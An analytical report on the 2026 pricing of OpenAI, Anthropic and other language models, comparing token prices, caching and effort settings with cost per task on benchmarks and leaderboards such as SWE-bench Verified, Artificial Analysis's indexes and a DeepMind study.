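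On easier tasks, GPT-5.5 saved no tokens. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ran both models with the same agent program on 500 problems from real software projects, 455 of which it classes as taking less than an hour. GPT-5.5 used 978,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 used 968,000. Because token use barely changed, cost per task rose 70 percent, close to the 68 percent rise in cost per million tokens and in the middle of OpenRouter's range. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2 percent. Vals AI lists GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort but gives no effort level for GPT-5.5, and says that it normally uses the provider's default. If that was medium, GPT-5.5 saved no tokens even at a much lower setting than GPT-5.4's.

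GPT-5.5 cost less per task than GPT-5.4 in only one of these tests, the one with by far the longest tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 90 minutes for each task, such as reproducing a research result or repairing a broken data-processing system. GPT-5.5 used 4.16 million tokens per task over 208 rounds, and GPT-5.4 used 10.9 million over 302. Under a standard that allowed small imperfections, GPT-5.5 solved seven of the 46 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved one.

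Li and colleagues attributed GPT-5.4's higher cost to its extra rounds "at comparable per-M token pricing", but GPT-5.5's prices were twice as high. GPT-5.5 still cost less because it used 62 percent fewer tokens, a result of shorter contexts as well as fewer rounds. Their figure for GPT-5.4's cost also seems slightly too low. They priced all input at the full rate, at which 10.9 million tokens would cost at least $27.25, which would make GPT-5.5's saving 23 percent instead of 19.

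Caching could remove the saving. Much of GPT-5.4's extra input must have been earlier context sent again, which would qualify for the cached rate. If 95 percent of GPT-5.4's tokens and 90 percent of GPT-5.5's had been cached input, and the rest fresh input, each model would have cost about $3.95 per task. The 90-minute time limit also complicates the comparison. Across all the models tested, 79 percent of unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out, so the figures mostly reflect the cost of running an agent for up to 90 minutes, whether or not it finishes.

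Together, the tests suggest that GPT-5.5 saves more on longer and harder tasks. The most useful evidence is the comparison between DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified, because both used mini-SWE-agent, though the effort setting is uncertain. Superconductor's tickets fit the pattern less well. They cost about as much as Vals AI's problems on GPT-5.4, but their cost rose by only 40 percent on GPT-5.5. Superconductor ran them in Codex, which OpenAI had tuned for GPT-5.5.

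The choice of agent software may affect cost more than the choice between the two models. When Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 in Codex instead of mini-SWE-agent, the cost per problem fell from $1.36 to $0.65, less than GPT-5.4 had cost in mini-SWE-agent. The score also fell, from 82.6 to 76.4 percent, but each solved problem still cost 48 percent less. Vals AI published no result for GPT-5.4 in Codex, so it isn't clear how much of that saving a customer could have had without switching models.

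## July to December 2026: OpenAI's later models and price cuts

OpenAI does not appear to have cut the price of GPT-5.5 in 2026. But eleven weeks after the launch, it was selling a model of about the same ability for half the price, and by late October for a fifth of the price or less. The price of its most capable model kept rising and reached $10/$50 in September.

In July, OpenAI began selling each generation in several sizes. Sol was the most capable GPT-5.6 model, Terra the middle one and Luna the cheapest. In September it added Astra, which ranks above Sol. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens.

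| Date in 2026 | Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Example task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | 31.3 |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | 62.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $0.50 | $30 | 68.8 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | 34.4 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $0.10 | $6 | 13.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, reduced | $2 | $0.20 | $12 | 27.5 |
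| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | 2.8 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional | $4 | $0.40 | $20 | 51.0 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 | 127.5 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 25.5 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 1.3 |
| By 26 October | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 24.0 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 | 12.0 |
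| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 96.0 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 24.0 |

The last column shows the cost of the five-call coding task, using the same token counts for every model. From GPT-5.6 onwards, the cost includes a new charge for writing text to the cache.

### GPT-5.6 and the 54 percent claim

Sol had the same list price as GPT-5.5, and Terra the same as GPT-5.4, but a cache charge slightly increased the cost. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), writing text to the cache now costs 1.25 times the fresh input price, while reading it back still costs a tenth of the fresh input price. In return, cached text lasts at least 30 minutes, and developers can mark where the reusable part of a prompt ends. In the coding example, where the next call reuses nearly all the fresh input, the charge makes Sol 10 percent more expensive than GPT-5.5. An agent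 that used to lose its cache during long pauses could still save money overall.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the new models as a response to companies' worries about cost. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that Sol was 54 percent more token efficient on agentic coding tasks, and that "every enterprise now is thinking about spend".

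OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain the 54 percent figure, so it's unclear what Altman was comparing Sol with. The closest claim there compares Sol with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model on general sale at the time. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, Sol scored 80 at max, a new effort level above xhigh, and Fable scored 77.2. Sol used less than half as many output tokens, which would fit a 54 percent reduction. If Altman was comparing Sol with Fable, the figure doesn't show how much a GPT-5.5 customer would save. The two companies' tokens may also contain different amounts of text.

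The phrase "54 percent more efficient" is also ambiguous. It could mean 54 percent fewer tokens for the same work, or 54 percent more work per token, which is 35 percent fewer tokens for the same work.

OpenAI's cost claims were not entirely consistent either. The announcement put Sol's cost on the Coding Agent Index about one-third below Fable's, but *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* put it at less than half of Fable's. Sol's list price was the same in both. OpenAI estimated many of its cost figures with simulations based on how its models behave in production, and warned that real results "may vary substantially".

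One customer has provided some evidence of savings. Lovable, which makes software for building apps, reported about 25 percent fewer steps and 35 to 48 percent fewer tool calls than with its previous model. OpenAI chose the quotation, which does not name the previous model.

Using fewer tokens per task doesn't always lower total spending. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers each generated more than twice as many output tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

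### The cuts of July and August

On 30 July, three weeks after the release, OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent. Sol's standard price stayed the same, but its fast service became better value. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes Fast mode as up to 2.5 times as fast as standard processing at twice the price. Fast mode therefore cost $10/$60 for Sol, 20 percent less than Priority had cost on GPT-5.5.

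OpenAI said that it could cut prices because serving had become more efficient, and that Sol had done part of the engineering under human direction. Sol rewrote the low-level programs that run on the GPUs, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments to improve speculative decoding, in which a fast process drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. This made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

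Those figures can explain Terra's price cut but not Luna's. Even if the two gains were separate and applied equally to all three models, they would lower the cost per token by only about 30 percent. OpenAI also mentioned better request routing, which it did not quantify, and smarter context management. But context management mainly reduces how many tokens a task needs, so it gives a provider little reason to charge less per token. Most of Luna's cut must have come from gains that OpenAI did not quantify, a lower profit margin, or both.

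Competition is a likely reason for OpenAI to accept a lower margin. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) places the cuts in the context of a year of falling prices at Anthropic, Google, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The cheapest rival models cost far less than Luna's original $1/$6. In September, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.15/$0.60 outside peak hours and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.14/$0.28, according to the price comparison in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

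OpenAI then cut Sol's price to $4/$20 from 21 August until at least 21 November. VeitB (2026) announced the change on OpenAI's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*. The title understates the cut for some customers, because the input price fell by 20 percent but the output price fell by a third. The coding task would cost 26 percent less, and a task made up almost entirely of reasoning would cost about 33 percent less. OpenAI's flagship cost less per token than GPT-5.5 for the first time since April, but still much more than GPT-5.4.

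### The price of the most capable model

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10/$50, less than two weeks after the flagship discount began. That was double GPT-5.5's input price and 67 percent more than its output price. OpenAI's best model now cost eight times as much for input and five times as much for output as GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model is for "the hardest end-to-end work", and OpenAI continued to sell cheaper models for other work.

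OpenAI defended the price with the argument it had used for GPT-5.5. In its business announcement, it said it had trained Astra to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries", at a lower cost per task. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch briefing, telling reporters, "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to the cost-management company CloudZero. He wanted buyers to judge the price of a completed task. To cost the same on the coding example, Astra would have to use about half as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and 60 percent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price.

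GPT-6 Astra cost $10/$50, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted the match and called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8/$40. Anthropic had already made the same 20 percent cut with Fable 5.2, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. The two companies' costs per token are unlikely to have been equal both times, so OpenAI probably based the price of its top model largely on Anthropic's.

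The price of cached input fell much further, from $1 to $0.40, below GPT-5.5's $0.50. That helps agents with long contexts, but GPT-6.2 Astra is still more expensive than GPT-5.5 for almost any realistic mix of tokens. On the coding task it would cost 54 percent more.

OpenAI's claims for GPT-6.2 Astra also rely on large token savings. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks in 55 fields, the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The new prices alone would lower the cost of the coding example by only 25 percent. With the same mix of tokens as in that example, the model would need to use at least 56 percent fewer tokens to cut the cost to a third.

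Savings of that size don't occur at every effort setting. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At max effort, the cost of the drawing rose from 63 cents on GPT-6 Astra to 89 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, despite the newer model's lower price per token. At xhigh, it fell from 34 cents to 18. This is one prompt, but it shows that the same effort setting can produce very different amounts of reasoning from one model to the next.

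### The price of GPT-5.5's level of ability

A customer who was satisfied with GPT-5.5's results did not have to accept these increases. OpenAI's July announcement gives scores for GPT-5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models on the same tests. The table shows some of these scores, which are percentages except for the two indexes.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
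| Intelligence Index v4.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| Coding Agent Index v1.1 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 74.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 46.9 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 72.5 | 83.0 | 68.3 | 58.5 |
| Finding details in 256,000–512,000 tokens | 81.5 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 41.3 |

Terra matched GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index at half the list price. It was a little better at coding and professional tasks, but worse at the very hard maths problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. Luna was as good as GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE's coding tasks at a fifth of the price, and from 30 July at a twenty-fifth. But it was a poor replacement for GPT-5.5 on very long documents, where it found only half as many of the details.

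A lower price per token may not save money if the cheaper model uses many more tokens. OpenAI's developer guide reported costs for one test, BrowseComp, which measures how well a model can search for obscure facts. According to the guide, GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 84.36 percent for $33.27, while Luna at xhigh scored 84.04 percent for $1.33, a 96 percent lower cost.

OpenAI described the $1.33 as the cost at launch, before the July cut. If that is right, Luna must have used about 80 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5.5. But the two costs differ by a factor of 25, which is exactly the ratio between GPT-5.5's prices and Luna's after the cut. OpenAI may have mistakenly applied the reduced prices and assumed that both models used the same number of tokens, in which case Luna would have cost about $6.65 at launch. Either way, the cost of reaching this score on BrowseComp fell by at least 80 percent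 in eleven weeks, and by at least 96 percent in total after the July cut.

GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September, cost $2/$10, half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A spokesperson told Franzen that the new rates were permanent, and OpenAI again attributed the cut to better caching and serving. At max effort, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.4 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 68.8 percent on DeepSWE, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). Both scores are above GPT-5.5's, but the DeepSWE score is 4 points below the one OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

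With GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI kept those two prices the same and halved the price of cached input to $0.10, which raised the caching discount from 90 to 95 percent. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* recommends the model for agents that reuse context across requests. The change saves only 6 percent in the coding example, because most of the remaining bill is for fresh input and output.

GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October at $1/$5, with cached input at $0.05, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* says that at medium effort it performed on par with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and scored 15 points above GPT-5.6 Terra, at about a third of the cost. OpenAI still recommended GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra for the most complex programming, according to *OpenAI，新模型价格砍半* (2026) by the Chinese business news outlet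 Yicai (第一财经). Yicai interpreted the low price as an attempt to win frequent, routine business tasks when OpenAI reportedly expected to use up as much as $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030.

For tasks that GPT-6.1 Terra can do as well as GPT-5.5, list prices fell in six months by 80 percent for fresh input, 83 percent for output and 90 percent for cached input. Terra's prices are also 60 to 80 percent below GPT-5.4's, so customers who switched to Terra for these tasks paid less per token than they had before the April increase.

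### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in December 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 14 October for all subscription plans. It advised Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.5模型10月14日下线* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家). The removal did not cover the API, where Artificial Analysis was still measuring the speed of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in the second half of November.

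OpenAI seems not to have set an API retirement date for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. It scheduled older models such as GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown around the beginning of December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026). The next shutdown, on 1 April 2027, covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 nano, a small version of GPT-5.4, according to Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026).

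GPT-5.5 probably still costs $5/$30 and GPT-5.4 $2.50/$15. The most recent listing of both, in the price tracker ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, is from 25 August and shows cached rates unchanged at $0.50 and $0.25. That listing may have been out of date, since it still listed GPT-5.5 as the flagship more than six weeks after GPT-5.6's release. But every price cut OpenAI announced between July and November was for a GPT-5.6 model or came with a new model.

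At those prices, even GPT-5.4 is no longer cheap. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2/$10, with cached input at $0.10. If it used the same number of tokens, it would do the coding example for 24 cents, compared with 31 cents for GPT-5.4 and 62.5 cents for GPT-5.5. A company that has thoroughly tested its software with an older model might still keep that model to avoid repeating the work, but it now pays extra to do so.

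## July to December 2026: cost-per-task leaderboards

OpenAI's newer models differ so much in token use that a price list can't show which is cheapest for a given job. By late 2026, several leaderboards published an average cost per task beside each model's score. Artificial Analysis did so for GPT-5.5 on its Intelligence Index and Coding Agent Index. Its latest figure is from October, when newer models offered the same score for much less money.

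### How Artificial Analysis averages the cost

In April, Artificial Analysis compared models by the total cost of running its Intelligence Index. That total is hard to apply to other work because it depends on the number of questions in the index. In June, Artificial Analysis added the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model. GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost $0.99 and took 3.7 minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.8 at max scored one point higher but cost $1.78 and took 6.4 minutes per task.

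The June announcement describes a plain average, the total cost divided by the number of tasks. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, describes a weighted one. It averages the cost of a task within each test, counting fresh input, cached input, cache writing, reasoning and answers. It then weights each test by its share of the index score:

cost per Intelligence Index task = Σ over tests (weight × cost of the test ÷ number of tasks in it)

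The weighting has a large effect because the tests differ so much in size. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the version in use since October gives 15 percent of the weight each to AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 short factual questions, and AA-Briefcase, which has 91 long office assignments. If a question costs 1 cent and an assignment costs $10, the plain average over all questions and assignments is about 30 cents, because there are about 33 questions for every assignment. If the two tests are weighted equally, the average is about $5.

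Real results show the same effect. Running version 4.3.2 of the index on Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8,708. Two of its ten tests had 6,657 tasks between them, so a plain average would have been at most $1.31 per task, but the weighted figure was $5.98. GPT-5.5's $0.99 in June also looks too high for a plain average, since 6,000 factual questions at that price would have cost more than the whole April run. Artificial Analysis may therefore have used weights from the start.

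The result blends the costs of short questions and long projects, so it reflects few customers' own tasks. It is useful for comparing models on the same version of the index, but is a poor basis for a budget.

### Reading a chart of score against cost

Artificial Analysis plots each model's score on the vertical axis and its cost per task on the horizontal axis, so the best value is towards the upper left. A "Pareto line" connects the models for which no other model on the chart scores at least as high for less money. A customer who cared only about this score and cost per task would choose a model on the line, and which one would depend on how much they would pay for a higher score.

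By autumn, GPT-5.6 Luna matched GPT-5.5's score at a much lower cost per task. On 25 October, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 at xhigh a score of 38 and a cost of $2.63 per task. In September, on the same series of the index, it had reported the same score for Luna at max, at $0.18 per task, or 93 percent less. Luna's tokens cost one twenty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5's at the time, but its tasks cost about one-fifteenth as much, so it must have used roughly 70 percent more tokens per task, weighted by price.

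GPT-5.5 was not much cheaper per task than OpenAI's most expensive model either. GPT-6 Astra at max scored 53 for $3.26 per task, 15 points more than GPT-5.5 for an extra 63 cents. Since Astra's input price was double GPT-5.5's and its output price was two-thirds higher, Astra must have used at least a quarter fewer tokens.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields including law, chip design and biology, has a similar chart. Its cost axis is logarithmic, so the same gap represents more dollars further to the right. In early November, its frontier consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Opus led with a score of 12.0, followed by Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. Astra was not on the frontier because Carbon scored higher and cost less. SemiAnalysis left Meta's Muse Wonder Full off the cost chart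 because the model had no public price. GDPx has no results for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4.

### Why results don't carry over between versions

GPT-5.5's score on the Intelligence Index fell from 60 at its launch to 38 in October because the tests had become harder. The table gives each score followed by the cost per task, except in April, when only the total cost of the whole run was available. Every row is for the model's highest effort setting.

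| Version and date in 2026 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4, 23 April | 57, about $2,800 in total | 60, about $3,360 in total | GPT-5.5 |
| v4.1, 16 June | | 55, $0.99 | Claude Fable 5: 60, $3.25; Claude Opus 4.8: 56, $1.78 |
| v4.3, 7 September | | | Claude Fable 5.1: 53, $7.63; GPT-6 Astra: 53, $3.26 |
| v4.3 series, autumn | 39 (estimated) | 38, $2.63 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58, $5.98 |
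| v5, 27 October | | | Claude Opus 5.5: 58, $10.04; GPT-6 Astra: 57, $6.24; GPT-6.1 Sol: 55, $1.27 |

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade several of the tests, and most scores moved by less than a point. The September updates changed the tests themselves. In v4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, whose projects represent weeks of work and include thousands of source files, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had nearly mastered. Three days later, v4.3 introduced harder command-line tasks and a test of business software.

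In v5, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private coding test and a set of scientific research tasks, and removed three older tests. Private questions or answers accounted for 60 percent of the weight, up from 20 percent in v4.1, which made it harder for companies to train their models for the index.

Cost per task was higher on v5, which is harder than v4.3. GPT-6 Astra's rose 91 percent, from $3.26 to $6.24, although its list price was the same. Claude Fable 5.1's rose 71 percent, from $7.63 to $13.04. Because the increases differ, v4.3 costs can't be converted to v5 costs with a single factor. GPT-5.5's rise from $0.99 to $2.63 likewise reflects longer tasks, since OpenAI had not raised its price.

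GPT-5.4 scored 39 in October, one point higher than GPT-5.5, but Artificial Analysis labels that score an estimate and gives no cost per task for it, so it is not good evidence that GPT-5.4 was better. In November, after the change to v5, Artificial Analysis showed neither an index score nor a cost per task for either model, so they can't be ranked against the current leaders.

The choice of tests also affects the ranking within a version. Six models each lead at least one of the nine tests in v5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores highest on command-line tasks, at 67 percent, but only 46 on the whole index, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Tests in which the model uses tools make up 70 percent of the weight, so a company that sorts emails or marks students' answers would learn little from v5 about its own costs.

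### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on the Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index covers only programming. It tests combinations of a model, an effort setting and an agent program, such as GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Codex. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each combination attempts every task three times, and the index weights its three tests equally in both score and cost.

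This makes it different from the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis runs the agent tasks in its own simple program, Stirrup. Vals AI's runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex and mini-SWE-agent had already shown how much the choice of program affects results. The Coding Agent Index is more useful to a Codex user, while a company that has built its own agent may learn more from tests that use one program for every model.

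Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, a page on a site that tracks coding agents, preserves three of the index's results from 9 June. All three models ran in Codex.

| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 65.3 | 4.8 million | $4.33 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 60.4 | 2.8 million | $2.21 | $0.79 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 53.6 | 2.5 million | $2.09 | $0.84 |

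At medium effort, GPT-5.5 cost only 6 percent more per task than GPT-5.4 and scored 6.8 points higher. Its token prices were double those of GPT-5.4, and it used 12 percent more tokens. If the mix of tokens had stayed the same, it would have cost 124 percent more per task.

The most likely explanation is caching. If output made up between 0.5 and 1 percent of the tokens, the cache must have supplied 77 to 80 percent of GPT-5.4's input and at least 97 percent of GPT-5.5's. Codex or OpenAI's servers may have become better at caching between the two runs, which would have benefited GPT-5.4 customers too. The 6 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

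In November, Artificial Analysis changed the method for its Coding Agent Index, which should reduce this problem. The index previously used the cache rate from the original test run. It now combines the token counts with live measurements of each model's typical cache rate, so a model's published cost can change even if nobody repeats the test.

Amplifying lists June's other leading combination, Claude Opus 4.8 at max in Claude Code, at $4.62 per task, about the same as GPT-5.5 at xhigh. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by Artificial Analysis, puts Composer 2.5, made by the coding company Cursor, at under 50 cents.

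Scores on this index can't be compared across versions either. OpenAI's July announcement gave GPT-5.5 a score of 76.4 on v1.1, 11 points more than in June. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 80 on v1.1 to 67 on v1.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCodex*. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis stopped giving partial credit for answers to questions about code. Artificial Analysis' *Codex vs. OpenCode* shows that by November, on v2.1, GPT-6.2 Astra at max in Codex scored 53 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 at max in OpenCode scored 40. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to compare results only within the current set of tests.

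### The MKA study: cheap tokens and expensive tasks

In November, Google DeepMind published a benchmark showing that token price can be a poor predictor of what a long task costs. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 professional assignments that depend on reading images, such as blueprints, radiographs and maps. Each assignment came with 2 to 45 files, and most required a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts wrote the assignments, taking three to eight hours to assemble and solve each one.

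All four models ran in Stirrup with the same tools, instructions, and limits of 250 turns and eight hours per task. A grading agent based on GPT-6 Luna checked each result against an average of 71 criteria. On a sample of 50 tasks, the agent agreed with human experts 96 percent of the time.

The scores in the table cover only the harder criteria, which at least one of four older models did not meet reliably. The last column shows the cost divided by the number of tokens.

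| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Turns | Cost per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 40.5 million | 129 | $35.28 | $0.87 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 7.1 million | 47 | $5.63 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 20.0 million | 91 | $10.29 | $0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 2.4 million | 29 | $6.03 | $2.48 |

Astra cost almost five times as much per token as Opus 5.5 but 41 percent less per task, because it used only an eighth as many tokens. A comparison based on cost per million tokens, like OpenRouter's, would have ranked Opus 5.5 as cheaper.

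Fable scored 2.2 points higher than Carbon, a difference that was not statistically significant, and cost more than six times as much. Carbon's 4.1-point lead over Astra was statistically significant. Google DeepMind has an obvious interest in a benchmark on which its own model offers the best value, but it reduced the scope for bias by using a rival's model as the grader, and Artificial Analysis hosts the public leaderboard. Each model attempted each task only once, so the margins of error don't include variation between runs.

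Depending on the model, 93.7 to 97.7 percent of the input came from the cache. Without caching, the models that used the most tokens would have been far more expensive. At the full input price, an average task would have cost about $83 on Opus 5.5 and $26 on Astra, making Opus 3.2 times as expensive as Astra instead of 1.7 times. A company whose agent invalidates the cache could pay close to those amounts.

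### Claude Opus 5.5: a lower price and a large bill

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is close to the opposite of GPT-5.5, with low token prices and very heavy token use on benchmarks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September at $4/$20, 20 percent less than Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The price of cache writes also fell 20 percent, to $5, and that of cached input fell 60 percent, to $0.20. Anthropic estimated that typical workloads would cost about 40 percent less, because the model also used fewer tokens per task.

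Opus 5.5's main token prices were all lower than GPT-5.5's, but on the v4.3 series of the Intelligence Index it cost $5.98 per task at max, more than twice GPT-5.5's $2.63 at xhigh. Opus generated 260 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with 88 million for GPT-5.5. The extra tokens may well have been worth paying for, since Opus scored 20 points higher.

Opus's list prices for input and output were 60 percent lower than those of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's previous flagship, but its cost per task on v5 was only 23 percent lower. Opus may have used many more tokens than Fable. Cached input may also explain part of the difference, because Anthropic had already cut Fable's price for it by 75 percent.

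None of this disproves Anthropic's estimate, which compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on typical work. The price cuts alone provide much of the saving. With the same token counts, the five-call coding task from earlier would cost 48 cents on Opus 5.5, down from 63.8 cents on Opus 5, a saving of 25 percent. A 40 percent saving would require Opus 5.5 to use about 20 percent fewer tokens of every kind. If it used a third more, the saving would disappear.

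The price cuts save more on long tasks with good caching. The average MKA task cost $10.29 on Opus 5.5. The same tokens would have cost about $17.70 at Opus 5's prices, so the price cuts alone save about 42 percent on this kind of work. Anthropic's estimate is plausible for agents, but a customer who sends single questions would save that much only if the model also used fewer tokens.

Effort also helps explain how a model can be economical in ordinary use but expensive on a leaderboard. On v5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at max for $10.04. Many customers will never use the max setting, so a chart that shows only that setting doesn't reflect how they use the model. Even at low effort, though, Opus was not the best value at its price. GPT-6.1 Terra at max cost $0.96 per task and was among the ten highest-scoring models, and GPT-6.1 Sol at max scored 55 for $1.27.

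### Effort, failed attempts and cost per correct answer

A leaderboard's cost per task normally includes failed attempts. On the Coding Agent Index, an attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, exceeds the time limit or stops because of a safety refusal. When a provider's safety system blocks a task, Artificial Analysis retries it up to ten times before recording a zero. If the agent switches to another model and finishes the task, the attempt counts as usual. The average excludes attempts with missing cost data.

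These rules stop failures from being hidden, but cost per task can still favour a model that fails quickly. In an extreme example from Moon's July experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 attempted one problem from the 2026 AIME, an American maths competition. With no effort setting, it gave the wrong answer five times out of five, at less than a tenth of a cent each. With effort set to high, it gave further cheap wrong answers and one correct answer that cost 39 cents. The first set of calls looks better on cost per task, even though it gave the customer nothing useful.

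Cost per correct answer avoids this. Moon assigned every paid call to one of five outcomes, including wrong answers and calls that returned no answer, and included every call in the total. Moon set the rules for classification and analysis before looking at the results. The study also covered two models besides Sonnet 5, each of which attempted each of the 30 problems once.

| Model and effort | Correct | Cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
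|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default (medium) | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Sonnet 5, default (high) | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5, set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0 cents | 8.7 cents |
| Claude Fable 5, default (high) | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

Explicitly setting Sonnet's effort to high, instead of using the default, raised the cost per correct answer by 13 percent. The median call cost almost the same under both settings, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents. The difference came from the expensive calls. One in twenty cost more than 32 cents under the explicit setting and more than 24 cents under the default.

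The experiment can't establish why. Moon queued the explicit call before the default one in every pair, so a change in Anthropic's service between calls could have contributed. Accuracy did not clearly differ. The estimated gain from the explicit setting was 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7.

In a smaller test in the same study, GPT-5.4 mini solved four of five competition maths problems at both low and high effort, but the average call cost 1.0 cent at low effort and 4.1 cents at high. A leaderboard's choice of effort setting could therefore quadruple a model's cost without changing its score, though five problems are far too few to show that high effort is useless for competition maths.

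The models answered Moon's problems correctly more than 90 percent of the time, so including failures added less than 10 percent to the cost of a correct answer. Failures add much more on hard benchmarks. If GDPx's scores are the percentage of tasks solved, Opus 5.5 completes about one task in eight, so each success costs about eight times as much as an attempt. GPT-6 Luna, which scored 5.1, needs about 20 attempts per success. Luna would be cheaper per solved task only if each attempt cost less than 43 percent as much as an Opus attempt, before counting the time someone spends identifying failed attempts.
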